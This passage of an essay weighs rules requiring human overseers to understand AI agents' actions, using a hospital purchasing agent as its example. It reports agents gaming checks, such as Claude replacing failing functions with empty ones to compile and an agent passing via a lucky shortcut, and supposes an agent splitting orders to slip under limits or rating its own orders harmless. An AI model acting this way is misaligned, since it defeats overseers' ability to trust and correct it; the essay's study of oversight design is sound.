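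A record can also include successes that were partly luck. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer. If they had checked only the result, they would have counted it as evidence that the agent could do the task.

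### The time it takes to review

Even good explanations take time to read. If the head of purchasing spends three minutes on each of 10,000 orders, she spends 500 hours a year, or two hours every working day. If one order in 20 takes an hour because she has to check a service log or call a supplier, the total nearly doubles to 975 hours.

At £30 an hour, 500 hours of review cost £15,000. If, as before, 100 of the year's orders are bad and the gate stops 98 of them, the review costs about £153 for each bad order it stops. The gate also stops 495 good orders, and if each of those costs the hospital £20 in delay and extra work, the figure rises to about £254. That is well worth paying if a typical bad order costs the hospital £1,000, but not if it costs only £30, as when the hospital overpays for toner by that amount.

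She may also need more than three minutes if she has to check what the agent did as well as what it proposes. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour, so reading 10,000 records of that length would take 5,000 hours, or nearly a year's full-time work for three people.

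The best evidence of what happens when work grows faster than the number of people reviewing it comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company met that goal by April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes. The total number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

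| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those reviewers may have understood the changes, but a silent approval doesn't show whether they did. If the hospital's agent began to place twice as many orders, its gate could weaken in the same way without anyone intending it.

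The company's code didn't get obviously worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the lost review had been unnecessary. But He and colleagues warn that these measures don't capture slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. They studied one company with unlimited AI budgets, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

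Other evidence suggests that people review less as AI does more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 code changes per quarter in open-source AI projects and found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. Human review rates were typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others, though this gap disappeared when the paper weighted the figures by contributor.

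Handing the review to AI may not solve the problem either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed software developers and found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulties caused by having more code to review. The survey can't settle the matter, because developers with too much to review have more reason to try AI.

Passi and Singh also warn that people grow complacent about reliable agents, much as the recruiters spent less time on the task when their AI system was more accurate. They recommend showing overseers a few informative signs instead of everything. One of the biologists checked an agent's analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and any other pattern means something has gone wrong. The head of purchasing could similarly look at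 a chart of how many days' stock the hospital has of each item. A check like this takes seconds but misses some errors. In the fly analysis, the plot would still look plausible if the agent shifted every label by one video frame.

### A million lines of code in 11 days

One engineer has already supervised a project too large for him to review line by line. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig left programmers to manage memory themselves, and their mistakes caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the translation took 11 days in May 2026.

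At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another corrected them. The reviewing copies saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, so the translator couldn't persuade them to accept it. Sumner watched the output, and when something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions instead of the code. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewers to reject long comments that excused workarounds. He accepted the translation once it passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

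Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but the translation added just over a million lines. Reading it all at 500 lines an hour would have taken about 2,000 hours, more than a year of full-time work. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program would have needed a year to translate it by hand, and says they would never have done it. A rule requiring him to explain every line first would have left Bun with its old bugs.

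He reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and that the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the new version since June. Willison (2026) checked this independently by searching his own copy of Claude Code, where he found the names of 563 Rust files.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that Bun's tests had failed to catch the bugs in the Zig version, so passing them is poor evidence that a million unreviewed lines are sound. The objection is fair, and the 19 faults are only those found so far. Kelley created Zig and Sumner works for Anthropic, so both have an interest in the matter.

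More explanation might not have prevented the known faults, though. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary instruction was inside a kind of check that Rust leaves out of the finished program. A reviewer who compared the two versions could have explained what the line was for and approved it.

Translating code is also an unusually good task to delegate in this way. Nearly every line has the same justification, that it does what the old line did, and the new program can be checked against the old one. The hospital has no comparable justification or check for a ten-year scanner contract. The weak version of the rule might have allowed the translation project.

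### What models lose by being easier to follow

Training models to give answers that people can check more easily may make the models worse at their jobs. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems with a method called a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, learned to judge whether they were correct. Sometimes the prover had to write a correct solution that the verifier would accept, and sometimes a wrong one that would fool it. As training went on, people with little time became better at checking the solutions the prover wrote when it had to be correct. But in that role the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss researchers call the legibility tax.

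A newer result suggests that developers can avoid at least some of this legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) attributes the tax partly to training one model to be both correct and easy to check. It keeps the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check. The solutions became easier to follow without making the system less accurate. The paper describes the gain in clarity only qualitatively and leaves a study with human readers to future work. It also suggests that the original tax may have arisen partly because the model could not reason before writing its proof.

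If the result holds up, the weak version of the rule could block fewer useful actions than its critics expect, because the hospital could keep its best agent and have another model explain the orders. This translator would help the strict version much less because, like any separate explanation writer, it might give a sound argument for an answer that the first model reached in some other way. Kulveit describes a similar problem with AlphaGo, which could easily pick out a few lines of play that agreed with its neural network's estimate. These might convince a spectator, who would still have only a superficial idea of why AlphaGo made the move.

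Mathematical answers are also easier to translate into terms an overseer can follow because correct ones usually have a proof. A good glove order that depends on faint patterns in thousands of past orders may have no short argument to translate. The rule would then block the order, much as training with MONA excludes strategies whose value no overseer can see.

### When doing nothing does harm

Under the explanation rule, the agent cannot act until the overseer has an explanation. Waiting is a safe default when the hospital has time, as it did with nine days' supply of gloves, but it is much less safe when supplies are nearly gone.

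Suppose that on a Friday evening the agent proposes to spend £5,000 on sterile drapes from an unfamiliar supplier. The head of purchasing can't work out why it chose that supplier, and nobody is answering the phone. If the drapes are unusable, the hospital loses £5,000. If they are good and she refuses them, it has to cancel operations on Monday at a cost of £50,000. With £50,000 to gain and £5,000 to lose, she should approve the order if its chance of success is above £5,000/£55,000, or about 9%, even if she thinks it will probably fail. This assumes that the worst outcome is a wasted £5,000. If the drapes might look sterile but not be, they could harm patients, and the order would need a far higher chance of success.

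One defence of the default is that people shouldn't give agents jobs that are dangerous to stop, such as running a power grid, until they know the agents much better. This is sensible advice for a new agent, but a job can become dangerous to stop after an agent has taken it over. The hospital could safely switch off its agent in the first month, when it still employed human buyers. If the hospital has since let them go, a blocked order may leave nobody to buy the drapes.

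The hospital could instead fall back on an order that the head of purchasing already understands, such as last month's order from the usual supplier. This would prevent many shortages but not the one that began when the usual supplier postponed its deliveries.

Blocked orders are also easy to overlook, because a good purchase that the hospital never made doesn't leave evidence the way a bad one leaves an invoice and a box of torn gloves. To find out which useful purchases the gate blocked, the hospital has to keep a record of the orders it refused and compare them with later shortages.

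### Faster competitors

Waiting is a bigger disadvantage when competitors don't wait. Suppose a factory fire leaves one large batch of gloves on the market, and two hospitals want it. If only one hospital's agent has to wait until its overseer can explain the purchase, the other's agent can buy the batch while the first hospital's head of purchasing is still reading. Either hospital would have a better chance of getting the gloves without the rule, whatever the other did. But if both dropped the rule, neither would have an advantage over the other, and both would have lost the protection.

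In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes something close to the explanation rule. An AI system would ask for a person's approval before any consequential action, and the approval would count only if the person understood the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks. The system might have to teach them the background first, and even quiz them. Schulman predicts that companies run by AI could act much faster than companies run by people, and he admits that there would be a lot of pressure to abandon the requirement because it would slow things down.

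Regulators could relieve this pressure by making every hospital keep a gate. But Schulman thinks their involvement might cause the most serious problem, because people whose jobs AI threatened would press regulators to stop it from doing things it should be allowed to do. He points to the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Similarly, a glove manufacturer that had lost business to cheaper rivals could demand ever more detailed explanations of the agent's orders, knowing that each one would delay the next purchase.

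A gate can also lose its effect while still in place. The company that He and colleagues studied kept human review, but its reviewers approved more changes without comment, and it eventually approved some changes automatically. A hospital that had to keep up with ungated rivals could still have its head of purchasing approve all 40 orders every morning, but with only ten minutes before her first meeting, she would have little time to review each one.

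## Narrower versions of the rule

A hospital that can't wait for an explanation of every order could still require explanations for some orders, or accept something easier than an explanation. Under four such proposals, the head of purchasing needs to understand only the most dangerous orders, only the policy behind an order, only how risky it is, or only whether the result is correct.

### Explaining only what is costly or hard to undo

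The simplest change is to keep the rule for orders that could do serious or permanent harm and let the agent place the rest. If 300 of its 10,000 orders a year qualify and the head of purchasing spends half an hour on each, explanations take 150 hours instead of 500. This largely answers the objection that the rule blocks useful actions, at least for the cheap orders that make up most of the agent's work.

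Someone has to decide which orders qualify. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who govern AI in companies and surveyed 370 executives. They report no threshold in money or probability. One practitioner insisted that a human validate any change to the settings on machinery, and others feared agents with permission to change data, because the damage might be irreversible. These practitioners drew the line by the kind of action and whether anyone can undo it. In the survey, 40% of executives rated human oversight of "high impact decisions" highly critical, but the paper doesn't define high impact. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI and stands to gain from such worries. A person can validate a machine setting without being able to explain it, so the answers support human approval more than the explanation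 rule.

How much irreversible harm an order could cause would be a better test for the hospital than price alone. The hospital can return £5,000 of unopened bed linen but not £900 of a drug that has to stay refrigerated, and a £40 box of connectors could kill a patient if they let a nurse attach a feeding tube to a drip. The agent shouldn't judge the harm itself, since it would have a reason to rate its orders as harmless if it were rewarded for quick approvals. It might also learn to split a £12,000 order into five orders of £2,400 to stay under a £3,000 limit, so the hospital should add up related orders before comparing them with the limit.

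Small harms that accumulate are a bigger problem, because 10,000 overpayments of £5 would all fall below any sensible threshold, so the hospital would still need to audit its orders in aggregate. Persuasive explanations also remain a danger for orders above the threshold, which include long contracts that the head of purchasing can't evaluate from the stock records.

### Explaining a policy once

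The head of purchasing could instead explain a policy that covers many orders. Suppose she decides that when the hospital has less than 10 days' supply of gloves, the agent may buy up to 30 days' supply from any approved supplier, at no more than 10% above the previous quarter's average price. She must be able to justify the policy and its limits. Ordinary software then checks whether each order complies. The agent's original order for 60,000 gloves would fail, because 30 days' supply is 36,000. Its revised order for 15,000, at 8% above the usual price, would pass without her seeing it.

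This saves her even more time, and the agent can't persuade software that compares only numbers. Where the agent's explanation does matter, a gate can check its claims against facts held outside the model, as Zhu and Wang (2026) propose in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*. Executives seem to like automatic limits. Of those Elsayed and Jones surveyed, 80.2% rated safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy as critical or highly critical.

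Such a policy allows some useful orders that nobody can explain, while capping what each can cost. The agent can avoid a supplier because of a pattern in delivery dates that nobody could put into words, as long as the supplier it chooses is approved and affordable.

The caps may allow more overspending than they seem to. If all 10,000 orders cost about £200 and had the same 10% limit, the agent could overspend by £200,000 a year without breaking the policy, four times the loss from overpaying by £5 on each order. The limit can also rise over time, because an agent that always pays 10% above the previous quarter's average raises the next quarter's average. By the fourth quarter it is paying 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, times the original price. Basing the limit on what other buyers pay would be safer. The policy could also cap each supplier's share of the hospital's spending, but someone would have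 to think of that in advance.

A policy also doesn't account for events its writer didn't foresee. If a manufacturer recalls its gloves on Tuesday, an order for them on Wednesday may still comply with the policy.

A broader policy could allow such surprises. "Keep the wards supplied at a reasonable price" is easy to explain and would rule out recalled gloves. But deciding whether an order complies with it takes as much judgement as explaining the order. A policy saves work only if someone who doesn't understand an order can still tell whether the policy covers it. A policy that precise begins to resemble the ordinary program that Robbins would have used from the start.

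### Letting a separate system judge the risk

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that another AI system, called a Scientist AI, do the judging. It would explain what it observes and predict what will happen. One part would propose theories of cause and effect, and the other would use them to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. The paper argues that an AI can pose the worst dangers only if it has intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own. A Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it would have little ability to act because it would output only probabilities.

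Used as a guardrail, it would examine an agent's proposed action before the agent took it. It would list the plausible readings of a safety instruction, estimate the chance that the action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that chance was too high. Suppose the hospital's instruction is that the wards must never run short of gloves. This could mean that stock must never reach zero, or that it must never fall below a week's supply. If an order leaves a 1% chance of reaching zero and a 12% chance of falling below a week's supply, the chance of violating at least one reading is 12%, because stock that reaches zero has also fallen below a week's supply. A guardrail with a 5% limit would block the order, although it almost certainly satisfies the more literal reading.

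A fixed limit works badly when doing nothing is dangerous too. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the chance of harm $p_1$ if the system goes ahead with the chance $p_0$ if it holds back. It holds back when

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the threshold. Suppose the hospital is running out of sterile drapes, and the chance of cancelled operations is 90% without a new order and 40% with one. A fixed 5% limit would block the order. The left-hand side of the formula is about −2.6, so the order passes for any threshold of zero or more.

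Under this version, nobody has to explain the agent's order, but the head of purchasing needs some reason to trust the estimate of its risk. A Scientist AI could show her the theories behind the estimate and answer questions about them. Still, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says the AI's more precise answers will generally remain uninterpretable, and compares them to the quick intuitions of a physicist who also knows the equations for flowing water. The hospital might therefore refuse an order because of a 12% risk estimate that nobody can fully trace.

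That may be easier to accept in a judge than in an agent, because the judge's training would not reward it for getting orders approved or for any other consequence of its answers. The design also treats "someone claimed this" and "this is true" as separate statements. When a manufacturer's email says the hospital urgently needs a new cooling pump, a Scientist AI should treat the email as evidence about the manufacturer as well as about the pump. This partly answers the objection about persuasive explanations.

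In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous even with its guardrail in place. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible predictors do this and that training never rewards it. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, if no record mentions that a brand of gloves tears, an honest predictor may rate the gloves as safe. Much of the argument also depends on a method for separating claims from facts, which so far is a set of requirements without a finished algorithm.

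Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or that AI could get around it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if the trusted system is that capable, and costs about as much to run, there is little reason to use the untrusted one. It also argues that a Scientist AI that filters requests to a more powerful agent can't reliably block all the harmful ones. The need for something to place the hospital's orders only partly answers the first objection, because an ordinary program could place them by repeatedly querying the Scientist AI about what would happen. Bengio and colleagues themselves say more research is needed to know whether a guardrail could guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals.

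The guardrail could also miss harm that builds up over many orders. A Scientist AI is meant to keep no memory between questions, because a lasting memory could help it develop goals. It would therefore judge each overpriced order separately and find almost no risk in it. Someone would have to ask it about the whole year's orders at once to detect the cumulative harm.

### Checking an answer nobody understands

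People can sometimes verify a result without knowing how anyone found it, or even why it is right. Mathematics provides the best example. If a proof is written in the programming language Lean, a computer can check that each step follows from the previous ones, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone finds it illuminating.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from a test of roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. One mathematician said that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

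The explanation rule would have mathematicians set such a result aside until somebody understood it, but if it has a Lean proof they can use it at once. Otherwise they have to rely on reading, and even experts miss errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told reporters that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most worried about the results without a Lean proof.

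A Lean check applies only to what is written in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. It also argues that faithfully translating ordinary mathematical language into Lean is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, a problem no program can solve in all cases.

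Even so, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the paper is an unfaithful explanation of a correct result. The check still holds because it never relied on the paper. But people can skip the reasoning only if they understand exactly what the computer has proved, so someone has to read the statement at the top of the Lean proof and make sure it is the one mathematicians care about.

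Many mathematicians want more than a certificate that a proof works, because understanding the proof can lead to other proofs. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports an independent advisory group's view that machine-made arguments don't remove the need for human understanding. The hospital has less need for this kind of understanding, since it mainly wants gloves.

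Nobody could build such a checker for most of the agent's actions, though. A proof's validity depends only on its text and fixed rules of logic. But whether a glove order is good depends on how many patients arrive next month, whether the supplier delivers and whether the gloves tear. It also depends on what the hospital wants from a glove, which it has never fully written down. The hospital often can't tell whether an order is good without placing it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* argues that in some situations nobody can judge how harmful an action is without carrying it out.

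The hospital can still check parts of an order. Software could prove that a delivery schedule never lets the stock fall below a week's supply, as long as the wards use no more than 1,200 gloves a day and every delivery arrives on time. If the usual supplier postpones a delivery, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. Checking plans this way protects the hospital from faulty reasoning, however persuasive, and lets it use some plans nobody understands. The software can also test the combined effect of a year's orders if somebody specifies that effect precisely. It can't show that the assumptions are true or that the hospital asked for the right thing.

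### Explanation as a legal requirement

A hospital can adopt any of these versions by itself, but a law could apply to every developer, so that competitors would not gain an advantage by skipping the explanations. Peter McCluskey has proposed such a law for advanced AI as an alternative to pausing its development. Developers would have to explain their systems' decisions through experiments like the engineer's reruns of the pump order, not by asking the systems for their reasons.

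McCluskey's simple example is a system that looks at a photograph of a leather oak, a small Californian oak, and decides whether it is a bush or a tree. Changing one pixel at a time would produce an enormous and useless list. Varying the plant's apparent height, trunk thickness or species would be better. He expects other, carefully vetted AI systems to suggest which features to vary and to do most of the testing. This depends on finding an automatic way to tell what the system has inferred about features such as height, which he thinks is mostly feasible.

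McCluskey is less confident about asking a system whether it plans to take over the world. Rewording the question wouldn't reveal much, because the answer probably depends on something else, such as whether the system expects to succeed. Testers might have to alter that belief inside the model and see whether the answer changes. He notes that a system made to believe it could succeed might try, but he would rather this happened during testing than at some unexpected time.

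He hopes that complying would be hardest for systems that use inhuman concepts. Developers would then have a reason to build systems that people can understand, which he expects to be easier to align. This is an attractive feature for a safety law, since it would slow risky designs more than safe ones. But a system that uses concepts nobody recognises could pass the tests as easily as one that uses human concepts of trees, if its answers happen to change with height and trunk thickness. The law would create the incentive he wants only if testers also looked for cases in which these familiar features failed to predict the answer.

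McCluskey also expects that any such law would either be so broad that it held back valuable software or have loopholes that defeated its purpose, and that people would argue constantly about whether an explanation was good enough. He thinks imperfect compliance could still make AI modestly more transparent, but doubts that a strong law is politically possible unless something alarming happens first. He was enthusiastic about the idea at first but ended up giving it only a lukewarm endorsement, which seems about right since he thinks the law might come close to banning progress in AI.

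The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much less demanding than the explanation rule. The two provisions that come closest to the rule concern systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, remember that they may trust it too much, and override or stop it. This mainly requires a general understanding of the system. An overseer who understands the system's usual mistakes well and can stop it could meet the requirement without being able to explain a particular decision.

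Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to obtain an explanation of particular decisions, but only after the decisions are made. The right applies when an organisation relies on the output of one of the high-risk systems the Act lists, and its decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must tell that person what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024) points out that a draft from early 2024 gave people only a right to request an explanation, and an organisation could have ignored the request.

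The high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It isn't obvious that the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter from these duties but depends on the same definition of high-risk systems.

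Neither article requires that someone be able to explain an action before the system takes it. Article 86 also entitles the affected person to an explanation, whereas the explanation rule requires that the overseer be able to explain the action. Neither article would normally apply to the hospital's agent, because buying supplies is not on the list of high-risk uses. If the hospital used AI to rank applicants for nursing jobs, a rejected nurse could ask what part the ranking had played, but the hospital would already have hired someone else.

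The Cardiff University article goes further than the Act. It applies the explanation rule only to high-stakes decisions, arguing that nobody should use an AI system for them if its decisions can't be explained.

### Three purchases

Suppose the agent proposes three purchases in one week. The first is a £400 reorder of bed linen from the usual supplier. The second is a three-year contract for a fixed quantity of syringes at £80,000 a year. The hospital now pays £100,000 a year for the same quantity. The third would switch suppliers for infusion pumps, which control how fast drugs enter a patient's vein. The new supplier would lend the hospital 300 pumps for free if it hands over its old ones and buys tubing for £2,500 a month.

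| Version of the rule | Bed linen | Syringe contract | Infusion pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain only high-stakes orders | No explanation needed | Explanation needed | Explanation needed, but a price limit could miss it |
| Explain the policy | Reordering policy covers it | Goes to the head of purchasing, as no policy covers it | Hospital should exclude it from every policy |
| Separate system judges the risk | Very low risk | Chance that the hospital needs fewer syringes | Chance that the supplier later raises its prices |
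| Check the result | Count the delivery | Check the sums, but not the forecast | Check the pumps' safety, but not future prices |

The bed linen passes easily, and any of these versions would spare the head of purchasing from reading about it.

The syringe contract would save £60,000 if the hospital kept using as many syringes as it does now. But the hospital would have to pay £80,000 a year even if it used fewer, and at the old price £80,000 buys 80% of the present quantity. The contract therefore loses money if use falls by more than 20%, which could happen if the wards switch to drugs that come in ready-filled syringes. Software can verify this break-even point. A Scientist AI might estimate how likely such a fall is, and the head of purchasing could ask the pharmacist about the wards' plans. The head of purchasing can then explain the contract without knowing how the agent found it.

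In the pump example, a £3,000 limit on each order wouldn't stop the hospital's £2,500 order for tubing. Yet if the hospital wanted to change back after giving up its old pumps, it would have to buy 300 new ones at £1,500 each, for a total of £450,000. The gate has to take into account the cost of leaving the new supplier, and before the hospital gives up any pumps, the head of purchasing should be able to explain why it would accept that cost. Neither past orders nor a separate risk estimate would help her much if the hospital had never made a similar change.

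She could make part of the decision reversible by asking to try ten of the new pumps on one ward for three months while the hospital kept all of its old ones. The trial would show whether the nurses could use the pumps safely, though it wouldn't show what the supplier would charge for tubing once the hospital had no other pumps.
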